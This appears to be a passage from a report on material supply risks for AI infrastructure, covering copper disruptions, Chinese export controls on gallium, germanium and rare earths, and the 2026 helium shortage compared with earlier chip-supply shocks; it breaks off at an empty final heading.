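Disruptions cut world copper mine supply by about 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, or over 6%, according to *Acid test*. The best-known was at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines, where a deadly mudflow halted work in September. Its operator, Freeport-McMoRan, declared force majeure, which releases a company from delivery contracts it cannot fulfil. Grasberg produced about half as much in 2025 as in 2024, a drop of nearly 400,000 tonnes based on S&P Global's approximate figure of 770,000 tonnes for the mine's annual output. The IEA does not expect a full recovery until 2028.

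The mudflow explains only part of the drop in Grasberg's output, which must have been lower even before the accident. At its 2024 pace, the mine would have produced about two-thirds of its 2024 total by September. Flooding also cut output at Kamoa-Kakula in the DRC to almost a third below its owner's forecast.

*Copper Hits Fresh Record* (Ordonez, 2025) attributes the December price record partly to lost output at the Grasberg mine and partly to expected tariffs. Both pushed prices up at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the lost output.

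The Cobre Panamá copper mine closed because of public opposition. The Canadian company First Quantum and its partners invested about $11 billion in the mine, which opened in 2019 and came to account for about 5% of Panama's economy. In 2022 it produced about 350,000 tonnes of copper, around 1.5% of world output. Panama's legislature approved a new contract for the mine in October 2023, and weeks of nationwide protests followed. In November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the government ordered the mine to close. In September 2025, Bank of America still listed it among the disrupted mines behind its higher copper price forecasts, which included an average of $11,313 a tonne for 2026.

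In Arizona, opponents have delayed Rio Tinto's Resolution mine, which has never produced any copper. The project lies under Oak Flat, a site sacred to Apache tribes, and needs 2,400 acres of federal land. A federal appeals court blocked the land transfer in 2025 but allowed it in March 2026. In September the court refused to reconsider its decision (Krol, 2026, *9th Circuit rejects Oak Flat rehearing*), but the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the project's opponents, plans further legal action. Rio Tinto has since approved another $144 million for the project (Jamasmie, 2026, *Rio Tinto injects $144M into Resolution Copper after Arizona land battle win*).

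Resolution still needs state permits for water, air and mine waste, and the ore is about a kilometre underground. Rio Tinto now says production could start in the mid-2030s instead of 2030. The IEA leaves the mine out of its supply forecasts for 2035, so a start by then would narrow the forecast gap.

A shortage of sulphuric acid can also reduce mine output. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from plants that use the acid to dissolve the metal out of ore. In 2026, the conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies of the sulphur used to make the acid, and China banned acid exports from May until the end of the year. Acid makes up about 13% of an average plant's costs, which owners can probably absorb while copper is so expensive. But some producers reportedly had only 30 to 60 days' supply left, and these plants cannot produce copper without acid.

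### What expensive copper would mean for AI

S&P Global gives the example of a 230-megawatt AI training site that costs $3 billion to build and uses 44 tonnes of copper per megawatt. That comes to 10,120 tonnes, which would have cost about $116 million at the December 2025 price of $11,500 a tonne. Copper's cost share is therefore 3.9%. By 21 October 2026, the price was 1.257 times as high, and the cost-share formula gives

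$$0.0388 \times (1.257 - 1) = 0.010$$

The site became 1% more expensive, or about $30 million.

Its price of $13 billion per gigawatt probably leaves out most of the accelerators. The 2.5 million A100 cards in the earlier one-gigawatt example alone would cost $25 billion at $10,000 each. Adding cards at that rate raises the cost of the 230-megawatt site by $5.75 billion and cuts copper's share of the total by more than half. The table shows what would happen if the price of copper rose further from $14,456.

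| Copper price | Rise in site cost, without accelerators | Rise in site cost, with accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Triples | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| Rises fivefold | 19.3% | 6.7% |

Few companies would cancel an AI data centre because its cost rose by 3%. Makers of air conditioners and cables have more reason to cut back, because copper is a larger part of their costs. The main effect of a high copper price would therefore be to shift copper from other buyers to AI companies. The supply disruptions of 2025 are a rough test, since they removed more copper than S&P Global estimates all the world's data centres used that year. The leading technology companies still put over $400 billion into capital investments in 2025, largely chips and data centres.

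A complete cut-off of copper supply is unlikely, but it could happen at the smelting stage because China has about half of the world's smelting capacity. Smelters elsewhere ran below 70% of capacity in 2025, so they could process more if they had the ore. But many of them may close, because the benchmark fee that miners pay smelters to process copper fell to zero for 2026.

A copper shortage is more likely to slow AI by delaying power lines than by delaying data centers directly. A data center developer can pay extra for the cables and transformers at its own site, but it also relies on regional lines that a utility has to build. Utilities often need regulators' approval to pass higher costs on to customers, so they may postpone work that an AI company would have paid for.

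## Gallium, germanium and rare earths under Chinese export controls

A copper shortage would mostly raise prices, and AI companies can pay more. The greater danger with gallium, germanium and the rare earths (a group of 17 chemically similar metals) is that buyers could not get enough at any price. China refines most of the world's supply, and since 2023 its government has used export licences and bans to control who can buy it. The controls have raised prices and stopped production at some car factories.

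### Where the metals come from

Refineries make alumina, the raw material for aluminium, by dissolving bauxite in a hot caustic liquid. They reuse the liquid many times, so small amounts of gallium from each batch build up in it. According to the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026), extracting the gallium becomes worthwhile at about 80 to 100 parts per million. The liquid typically contains 30 to 80, though it can reach 300 in plants that have run for a long time.

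Most of the refineries with gallium extraction equipment are in China, because the Chinese government required its growing aluminium industry to install it. Chinese output rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015, and the cheap gallium drove producers in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan and the United Kingdom out of the market. *Gallium*, a USGS summary (Schnebele, 2026), estimates that China made 99% of the world's 900 tonnes in 2025. Japan and Russia made the other 9 tonnes.

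Germanium comes mainly from zinc smelters. When they roast the ore, germanium collects in the flue dust at 10 or more times its concentration in the ore. Plants dissolve the dust in acid, separate the germanium and turn it into germanium dioxide or metal. Plants can also recover germanium from the ash of some brown coal. The Payne Institute puts China's share of world supply at 88%, but the figure is rough because most producers do not publish their output.

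Gallium and germanium are by-products, so their output responds weakly to price. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimates that a 10% price rise increases output by about 4% for gallium and 7% for germanium, and reduces use by only about 5% for gallium and 2.5% for germanium.

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust but hard to separate from one another. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the strongest type of permanent magnet. In 2005, its share of magnet production was about 50%.

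### What they do in AI hardware

Nearly all processors and memory chips are silicon, though some advanced ones contain thin layers of silicon-germanium. The equipment around the chips uses gallium, germanium and rare earths:

- **Power supplies:** Gallium nitride switches faster than silicon and withstands higher voltages, so power converters that use it can be smaller and waste less electricity.
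- **Optical links:** Gallium arsenide lasers send data over short distances. Other lasers and light detectors use indium phosphide, as USGS's *Indium* (2026) describes. Germanium in the core of an optical fibre helps to keep the light inside.
- **Motors:** Rare-earth magnets drive cooling fans and disk drives, and they help to position wafers precisely in chipmaking machines.

Builders could replace gallium nitride power converters with silicon ones, which are somewhat less efficient. Copper cables can replace optical links between neighbouring racks, but not across a large data centre. A shortage of the lasers or detectors used in optical links could therefore leave finished accelerators idle, even though each link contains very little of the export-controlled materials.

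### The controls from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for all exports of gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of both metals to the United States |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign-made parts that contain Chinese rare earths |
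| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the October rules and the ban on sales to the United States |
| January 2026 | Tighter controls on sales to Japan of goods with military uses |
| November 2026 | Suspension of the October rules extended to 10 January 2027, and of the US ban to 27 January 2027 |

*China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) report the two extensions of China's export-control suspensions. Many controls still apply. Gallium and germanium exporters need a licence whatever the destination, and they may not sell to American military users. The April 2025 rare-earth controls also remain, although China has begun giving general licences to selected exporters (Johnston, *Rare Earths*, 2026).

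Sales to the United States did not resume quickly after China suspended its ban. On 8 December 2026, AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026) reported that China had approved its first gallium shipment to the United States since licensing began. The shipment was less than a tonne, or under three weeks of American consumption. If the report is right, licensing had already stopped direct sales more than a year before the ban, and they stayed at zero for about a year after the suspension. Officials' licensing decisions have therefore mattered more than whether the ban was in force.

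China also restricts sales to individual companies. In February 2026 it blacklisted 20 Japanese companies, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. It added ten American companies in June, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in July China added 14 European organisations, including InPACT, a French maker of indium phosphide wafers. The July notice also forbids companies outside China from passing Chinese goods with military uses to those organisations.

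### What happened to exports and prices

China's gallium exports rose 20.6% in 2025, during the ban on sales to the United States, according to Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025*. But gallium also became more expensive. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that the price inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, as buyers worried about supply and stocks elsewhere ran down. Exporters had to name a committed end user for every sale, which made it hard for traders abroad to rebuild those stocks.

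American importers paid an average of $439 a kilogram for gallium in 2024 and $580 in 2025. By June 2026, CyprusNews.eu's *Γάλλιο*, a story about new American reference prices, reported that the price was rising towards $3,000. Even at that price, the 80 tonnes that data centres may need in 2030 would cost $240 million, a tiny fraction of what the leading technology companies invest each year.

American gallium imports fell slightly in 2025, from about 84 to 78 tonnes, counting both the metal and the gallium in gallium arsenide wafers. Schnebele estimates that metal imports more than doubled, from 11 to 25 tonnes, but this doesn't show that the ban failed, because most of the gallium arrives in wafers. Wafer imports fell from 152 to 110 tonnes, and gallium makes up about 48% of a wafer's weight.

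Some Chinese gallium probably reached the United States through third countries. The United States imported 25 tonnes of gallium that year, nearly three times what all producers outside China extracted from ore, even though China had approved no direct shipments. Recycled gallium and old stocks could account for part of the difference, so the amount of rerouted Chinese metal is uncertain.

Germanium buyers have had a harder time. China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 but only 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025 (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*). The average European price rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025 and had reached $5,380 by October. American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, but companies bought more germanium dioxide, so total germanium imports fell by only about a quarter. Belgium received 26% of China's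 exports in 2025 and is one of the main suppliers to the United States, so Chinese germanium may also be reaching the United States through Belgium.

Exports did not recover soon after the suspension. Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026) shows that Chinese exports of wrought germanium were 69% lower in December 2025 than a year earlier. Chinese germanium output was also 19% lower in February 2026 than a year earlier, so the controls may not be the only reason exports fell.

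### Who lost output

Carmakers had the clearest production losses. Exports of the seven controlled rare earths and magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed plants. China then granted more licences and exports recovered, but magnets from other countries remained much more expensive than Chinese ones.

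There is some evidence of disruption in the chip industry. AXT, an American company that makes all its wafers in China, had to obtain permits in 2023 to resume shipping gallium arsenide and germanium wafers to certain customers. But American companies' reported gallium consumption rose from 18.7 to 19 tonnes in 2025, and their stocks barely changed. Those figures suggest the ban did not cause a general shortage among American users. They are weaker evidence about AI hardware, much of which comes from factories in Asia.

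Japan faced a more abrupt interruption in 2026. Silverado (2026), an American policy group, found that China's exports of controlled rare-earth metals and compounds to Japan fell from over 100 tonnes a month in late 2025 to zero in January and 7.1 tonnes in February. Finished magnets continued to arrive. Gallium shipments to Japan also stopped for four months before resuming, Nurmamat reported in June (*China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, 2026). A company with six months of gallium in stock could have kept working through the suspension.

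### The 2010 dispute with Japan

Japan had faced a similar interruption in 2010. That September, its coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and rare-earth shipments from China to Japan then stalled for about two months. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. It had also cut its rare-earth export quotas that summer, so the effects of the dispute are hard to separate from those of the quotas.

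Rare-earth prices rose many times over by the middle of 2011, then fell as manufacturers used less and other countries opened mines. The Japanese government and the trading company Sojitz helped finance Lynas, an Australian rare-earth producer that is still operating. China ended its export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The IEA reports that Japan's measures eventually reduced the country's total rare-earth demand by 30% from the 2010 level.

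New mines elsewhere reduced China's share of rare-earth mining, but China continued to dominate refining and increased its share of magnet production. The shortage had persuaded investors to build mines and separation plants, but it did not last long enough to make all of them profitable. New competitors struggled when prices fell, and the American producer Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015.

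The newer controls are also harder to avoid. The earlier quotas limited how much raw material left China, whereas licences let officials decide which companies can buy. The newer controls cover magnets and the technology for making them, so a country that opens its own mine may still depend on China for the later steps of production.

### The USGS estimate of a complete cut-off

The USGS study estimates how much the United States would lose if China stopped all its net exports of gallium and germanium, to every country, for a year. This is a much broader cut-off than the December 2024 ban, which let other countries keep buying. The study uses data from 2021 and 2022, before the controls began.

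They first calculated how far the price would have to rise outside China to bring supply and demand back into balance:

$$n_s = \left(\frac{P'}{P}\right)^{e_S} - \left(\frac{P'}{P}\right)^{e_D}$$

Here $n_s$ is the fraction of supply outside China still missing after companies and governments have used their available stocks, and $P'/P$ is the new price divided by the old one. For gallium, the price elasticities of supply and demand, $e_S$ and $e_D$, are 0.40 and −0.53. Producers outside China can increase output only until they reach full capacity.

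As a result, the price of gallium is more than 2.5 times as high, and the amount available outside China falls by 39.5%. Germanium is affected much less, with a 26% price rise and a 5.5% fall in availability, because other countries had larger stocks and produced more of it themselves.

The researchers assumed that American supply would fall by the same percentage as supply in the rest of the world outside China. They then used a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another to calculate the output levels that would change the original pattern least without using more gallium or germanium than was available. Only the part of an industry that uses the metal loses output directly, but its customers may then have to cut back too.

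| Exports that stop | Loss of US output | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The gallium loss is about 0.013% of the American economy, but 23 times what American importers paid for gallium metal and gallium arsenide wafers in 2025. Chipmakers and makers of related devices bear 46.5% of it. Circuit-board assemblers, computer makers, producers of vehicle electronics and many other industries share the rest. Higher gallium prices cause only 6.1% of the loss, and nearly all of the remainder comes from products that companies cannot make.

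The gallium estimate depends heavily on idle plants outside China. The published results imply that the cut-off removes about 86% of the supply outside China and that restarted plants replace more than half of that loss. But several of these plants closed between 2013 and 2016, and the researchers say it is unclear how soon they could reopen. If none reopened within the year, supply would fall by the full 86%, and the formula would give a price nearly 40 times as high, though estimates based on ordinary price changes are unreliable for such an extreme case.

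The calculation also treats different forms of each metal as interchangeable, so the loss could be larger than estimated if purification equipment is in short supply. But it leaves out customers switching between products, such as from fibre-optic to wireless links, which would make the loss smaller.

For AI companies, the model's most important omission is the harm to the United States if foreign factories run out of gallium and stop shipping finished devices. If an American data centre could no longer get optical parts from Asia for this reason, the $3.4 billion would not include that loss.

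### Whether the controls will lose force

People who consider the controls a serious threat point to the rules that China suspended in November 2025. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, warned that these rules covered products with even trace amounts of Chinese material and increased the risk to semiconductor supply. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, including over $3 trillion in the car industry. It also lists data centres among the vulnerable sectors.

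The IEA figure is about 1,900 times the USGS one, but they measure different things. The IEA added up the value of products that depend on rare earths, while the USGS estimated lost American output after adjustments in stocks, prices and the use of spare plants. The IEA figure is therefore better read as the value of production exposed to the controls than as a forecast of losses. Full enforcement would also hurt Chinese exporters and invite retaliation, which may be why China has so far preferred selective licensing.

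Those who expect the controls to weaken argue that high prices and fear of another cut-off will lead to new supply elsewhere. The Payne Institute lists these planned additions to gallium capacity:

| Country | Planned capacity (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| Germany | 60 |
| Australia | 55 |
| Canada | 40 |
| Kazakhstan | 15 |
| India | 10 |

The total of 180 tonnes exceeds China's 2022 net exports of 159 tonnes. But Germany's share would come from a plant that closed in 2016 and has not restarted, although its owner announced plans in 2021 to reopen it. The backers of the Australian project, including Sojitz, aim to reach full output by 2028. In Canada, Rio Tinto and its partner had extracted their first gallium by May 2025, but only in a research project. In the United States, the government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

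These plants may find it hard to compete. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* puts American production costs more than 20% above China's and quotes the economist Ian Lange, who warns that the market is so small that it would crash if too many plants opened. China already has about 700 tonnes of unused annual capacity, several times what it exports. If it relaxed the controls, the price could fall far enough to close the new plants, much as happened with rare earths after 2010. Long-term purchase contracts would reduce that risk, and AI companies could afford the extra cost of the small amounts they need.

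New germanium supply is also some way off. Korea Zinc plans to produce about 10 tonnes a year from 2028, roughly a quarter of the annual drop in Chinese exports since 2023. The operator of a plant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that processes old smelter waste has said the plant could provide 30% of world supply, but in 2024 the USGS could not tell whether it had started production.

China's influence will probably last longest in magnets. The IEA expects existing and expanding operations outside China to supply about half of the mined rare earths that other countries will need for magnets in 2035, but only a quarter of the refined metals and less than a fifth of the magnets. Meeting all of that demand would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. New plants would also need specialised equipment that few companies outside China make, and China banned exports of rare-earth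 processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

Stockpiles could help sooner. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of vulnerable rare-earth and magnet imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. But buyers have to build the stockpile while China is still granting licences, and they need to stock the right parts, since raw gallium would do little for a data-centre builder waiting for finished lasers.

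## Helium, neon, quartz and water for chip factories

Helium buyers had almost no warning in March 2026, when war in the Persian Gulf stopped production in Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's supply. Gallium buyers, by contrast, could build up stocks while China was still granting licences. Since 2019, chipmakers have also faced sudden losses of process chemicals, water, neon and very pure quartz. Because each loss was caused by war, weather or a diplomatic dispute, and not by a change in demand for chips, its effect on chip output is easier to see.

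### What helium does in a chip factory

Fabs use helium mainly to carry heat away. During etching, they blow it across the back of the wafer to keep its temperature even (Chan 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). Helium also cools the ASML machines that print the finest circuits and carries reactive chemicals into the chambers where thin films form, and technicians use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment because its atoms slip through gaps that stop other gases (Tom's Hardware, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*). The head of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor estimates that 40–50% of the machines in a fab use helium, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026).

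Helium has no good substitute in any of these uses. Data centres also depend on helium because most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more contain it. Helium is much less dense than air, so the disks spin with less drag and manufacturers can fit more of them into each drive.

Most helium is a by-product of natural gas. Qatar's Ras Laffan plant separates it while liquefying natural gas for export, so when the plant stops, helium production stops too, whatever the price of helium. The helium travels as a liquid at −269°C in insulated containers, which hold it for 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes. Suppliers can store it for much longer as a gas in underground salt caverns, but very few of these exist.

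### The loss of Qatari helium in 2026

Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Qatar's state energy company halted production at Ras Laffan on 2 March 2026, after Iranian drone attacks, and declared force majeure two days later. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, which trapped about 200 of the special containers used to ship helium. These containers cost around $1 million each, and there are few spares. More strikes on 18 and 19 March caused damage that will take years to repair, and the company cut its annual helium exports by 14%.

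The lasting damage removed only 14% of Qatar's output, about 9 million cubic metres a year and less than 5% of world supply. The rest of Qatar's supply was lost because undamaged equipment stood idle and ships could not safely leave the Gulf. Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock* puts annual supply before the war at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million. Without Qatar, supply would fall to about 121 million, which is 49 million short, or 29% of demand. The damage alone would have removed less than two-thirds of the 14 million surplus. The length of the shortage therefore depends more on when ships can safely use the strait than on how long repairs take.

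The spot price of helium doubled within three weeks. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* reported that it had tripled by October. But spot sales normally make up only about 2% of the market, and prices under long-term contracts rose much less. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced an average price increase of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

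In March, the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth said the shortage was a few weeks from hitting buyers. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's memory chips, looked especially vulnerable because it bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan may have been even more dependent. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. The market research firm TrendForce relays a much lower figure for helium, about 30%. That is close to Qatar's share of Taiwan's natural gas imports, so someone may have confused the two.

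The expected disruption to chip production did not appear. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*). The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin each quarter. In late June, Petroni and Orru reported that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had kept producing normally and that TSMC expected no significant impact (*Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*).

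Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which have good reason to reassure customers. A stoppage at a large fab would be hard to hide, but a small slowdown might not show up in sales figures. The evidence since June is also thinner. QFC, Qatar's financial-centre authority, had warned of meaningful limits on chip production if the disruption lasted through the end of the summer, and the disruption did last that long. In November, a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closing (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). One of Polar's three suppliers had restricted its deliveries, according to the same article.

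### Why chip production continued

Stocks bought chipmakers some time. Suppose a factory holds enough helium for $K$ months of normal use and still receives a fraction $f$ of its normal deliveries. Its stock then lasts for

$$T = \frac{K}{1-f}$$

months. A South Korean factory that has three months' stock and loses only the 65% that came from Qatar can run for 3/0.65, or 4.6 months. If it replaces half of the lost helium, it can run for more than nine. Tom's Hardware cites a lower estimate of about six weeks' storage, which would last about nine weeks if the factory lost the same 65% and replaced none of it.

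The larger estimates probably include deliveries under contract as well as the helium on site. SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others* reports that South Korean chipmakers had enough to last through at least June, but also that containers hold liquid helium for only about 45 days. Either way, stocks alone cannot explain how chipmakers went eight months without a known stoppage, so they must have found other helium or used less.

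Much of the replacement helium came from the United States, the world's largest producer. American helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began, Cailian Press reports. By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Intel and Micron had less to replace because they already bought most of their helium from American sources.

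The caverns allowed exports to grow faster than production. In 2025, the gas supplier Linde opened one in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic metres) of helium, which is more than Qatar produces in a year. It may not have been full in March, but an analyst at Moody's told Petroni and Orru that existing caverns held more helium than chipmakers use in a year. Air Products, another large supplier, also drew on a cavern in Beaumont to keep serving its customers. Helium from caverns still has to be shipped to Asia in containers, which is partly why Kornbluth expected the first months to be the worst.

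Recycling reduced the amount of helium that some factories had to buy. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. At 80% recovery, a factory buys 20 units for every 100 it uses. If it can raise recovery to 90%, it buys 10, so it can lose half its deliveries without cutting production. A factory that already recovers 90% has much less room to improve, and one with no recovery equipment has to install it first.

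Long-term contracts also helped, but a supplier that declares force majeure can stop deliveries, so a contract is most useful when the supplier has another source of helium. Samsung and SK Hynix arranged gas supplies from large international companies during the spring.

Finally, chipmakers could pay more than almost anyone else. The Moody's analyst considers this the main reason that production held up, and Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) made the same argument in April. In October, helium traded at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. If chipmakers use a quarter of the world's helium, or about 42 million cubic metres a year, their annual supply would cost about $1.8 billion at the top of that range. The leading technology companies' capital investments in 2025 were more than 200 times as large. Helium is such a small share of a chip's cost that even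 a much higher helium price would add little to it.

Outbidding other buyers probably only partly explains how chip factories got helium, because suppliers also ration it by importance. Kornbluth says chipmakers and medical users are supplied first when helium runs short. A factory with this priority would have received helium even without offering the highest price. The available evidence cannot separate the effect of priority from the effect of price.

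### Who went short instead

Protecting one group of users means larger cuts for the others. If a shortage amounts to a fraction $g$ of demand, and protected users account for a fraction $q$ of it, everyone else has to cut back by

$$\frac{g}{1-q}$$

With a supply gap of 29%, if only chipmakers were protected, and they account for a quarter of demand, other users would lose 39% of their helium. Hospitals also need helium to cool MRI magnets, and Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* puts healthcare at 25–30% of demand. If hospitals were protected too, the remaining users would lose about 60%. Withdrawals from caverns and extra recycling would have made the actual cuts smaller.

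Research laboratories were among those remaining users. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) reports that at the end of April, a chemist in St Louis was hearing of laboratories that had their allotments cut in half. In Japan, facilities without equipment to turn their helium back into liquid were increasingly having to shut down instruments. A laboratory in Connecticut found a new supplier but had to pay twice the price.

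Linde's customers had very different experiences. The company told investors that it was largely insulated from the disruption and was focusing on its existing commitments. But a scientist at the Martinos Center, a biomedical imaging centre in Boston, said that Linde had declared force majeure and could not supply any liquid helium for the time being. Without another source, the centre would have to shut down a magnet it uses to scan rodents.

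Chinese chipmakers may also have had a harder time than their competitors. Trivium China reports that few of them had large stocks or good recovery systems, and that smaller ones could run out within weeks. The price of the purest helium in China rose 110% after the end of February, and most suppliers stopped quoting spot prices to serve customers with long-term contracts. The reassuring statements from TSMC and European chipmakers are not evidence about Chinese chipmakers' factories.

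### Helium supply at the end of 2026

In June, during peace talks, a source told Zawya that QatarEnergy could within a month restore gas output to the level its undamaged equipment allowed (*QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output*). Qatar resumed some helium production and shipping in the second half of the year, according to Cailian Press, but volumes were still far below pre-war levels. In late October, St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, still described Qatar's exports as severely curtailed. A full recovery could take three to five years.

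Other governments have tightened the market further. Russia introduced export controls in April, and ADI Analytics' *Helium supply and the Middle East* reports that they will last through 2027 so that Russia can keep helium for the optical fibre that guides military drones. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). China imports more than 85% of its helium, so the ban probably removed little from the world market, but it suggests that the Chinese government expected a long shortage.

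The United States no longer has a national helium reserve, having finished selling the federal helium system to the gas company Messer in 2024, less than two years before the war. In October 2026, the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers.

New sources of helium will take time to develop. Canada has about a fifth of the world's helium reserves but only 2% of production, and it has no plant to liquefy the gas for long-distance transport, according to Krugel's *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (2026). In December, Oman announced a plant that could produce 1,000 tonnes a year (nearly 6 million cubic metres), or about 9% of Qatar's output in 2025, according to MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026). The plant would be in Sur, outside the Strait of Hormuz.

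### Four other supply shocks

#### Japanese chemicals, 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. Chip factories use two of them, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, the latter to etch and clean wafers. The third, fluorinated polyimide, goes mainly into displays. Japan had supplied over 90% of South Korea's imported photoresist and about 44% of its imported hydrogen fluoride.

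Hydrogen fluoride shipments almost stopped in August, but Japan approved some exports within about two months. Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks, imported from other countries and tested South Korean products. Neither is known to have stopped production. The memory industry also had unsold chips at the time, so a short interruption would have done little harm. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but by then its hydrogen fluoride producers had lost much of their South Korean business.

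#### Water in Taiwan, 2021

Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water between steps. Before Taiwan's 2021 drought, TSMC was using roughly 150,000 tonnes of water a day there. No typhoon made landfall in 2020, and by spring 2021 the drought was the island's worst in more than half a century. The government cut supplies to large industrial users in the worst-affected areas by up to 15%. TSMC trucked in water and relied on its recycling systems, which already recovered more than 85% of its process water.

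Its sales rose by about a quarter that year in dollar terms. Farmers bore much more of the shortage. The government stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares and compensated them, so chipmakers did not have to outbid them for water. Heavy rain ended the drought in early summer, before it could show how fabs would cope with a much larger cut.

#### Ukrainian neon, 2022

Neon is the main gas in the lasers of the lithography machines that print most chip layers, though ASML's most advanced machines use a different light source. Large air-separation plants, often at steelworks, produce crude neon. Before Russia's full-scale invasion, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production within weeks of the invasion.

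Neon prices rose more than tenfold in some markets, yet no large chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon, and world chip sales reached a record that year. An earlier price spike, after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, had led chipmakers to find other suppliers and use less neon in each laser. Chinese producers also increased their output. This recovery is the best evidence that the industry can permanently replace a large source, but weaker demand for phones and computers during 2022 made the adjustment easier.

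The war also worsened a helium shortage. Physics Today's *Helium is again in short supply* reported that four of the five major suppliers had declared force majeure and were limiting customers to 45–60% of their contracted amounts. Qatar's plants had been down for maintenance, and one of Algeria's had closed so that its gas could go to Europe by pipeline.

#### Quartz from Spruce Pine, 2024

Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, supplies most of the very pure quartz used to make the crucibles for melting silicon. Estimates of its share range from about 70% to 90%. Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, and the two mining companies there, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work. Sibelco began shipping again about two weeks later.

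Crucible and wafer makers had stocks, and chipmakers had plenty of wafers, so the loss never reached the fabs. Demand was also weak from solar panel makers, who use the same kind of crucible. The stoppage was far too short to show what would happen if the mines closed for a year.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Supply lost | Price response | Duration | Effect on chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
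| Chemicals, South Korea, 2019 | Most Japanese hydrogen fluoride; delays to photoresist | Private contracts, no clear market price | About two months at its worst | No known stoppage |
| Water, Taiwan, 2021 | Up to 15% of supply to large users | No market price; extra cost of trucks | A few months | None visible |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of world chip-grade supply | More than tenfold in some markets | Lasting, but other producers filled the gap | No known stoppage |
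| Quartz, 2024 | Most of world crucible-grade supply | No lasting rise | About two weeks before shipments resumed | None visible |
| Helium, 2026 | About a third of world supply | Spot price tripled; contracts rose less | Nine months so far, with a partial restart | No known stoppage |

The danger of a supply interruption depends more on how long it lasts compared with stocks, and how quickly other producers can replace the lost supply, than on the share of supply lost. The quartz interruption involved the largest share but was probably the least serious, because stocks lasted through all of it.

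### Whether chipmakers could absorb a larger shock

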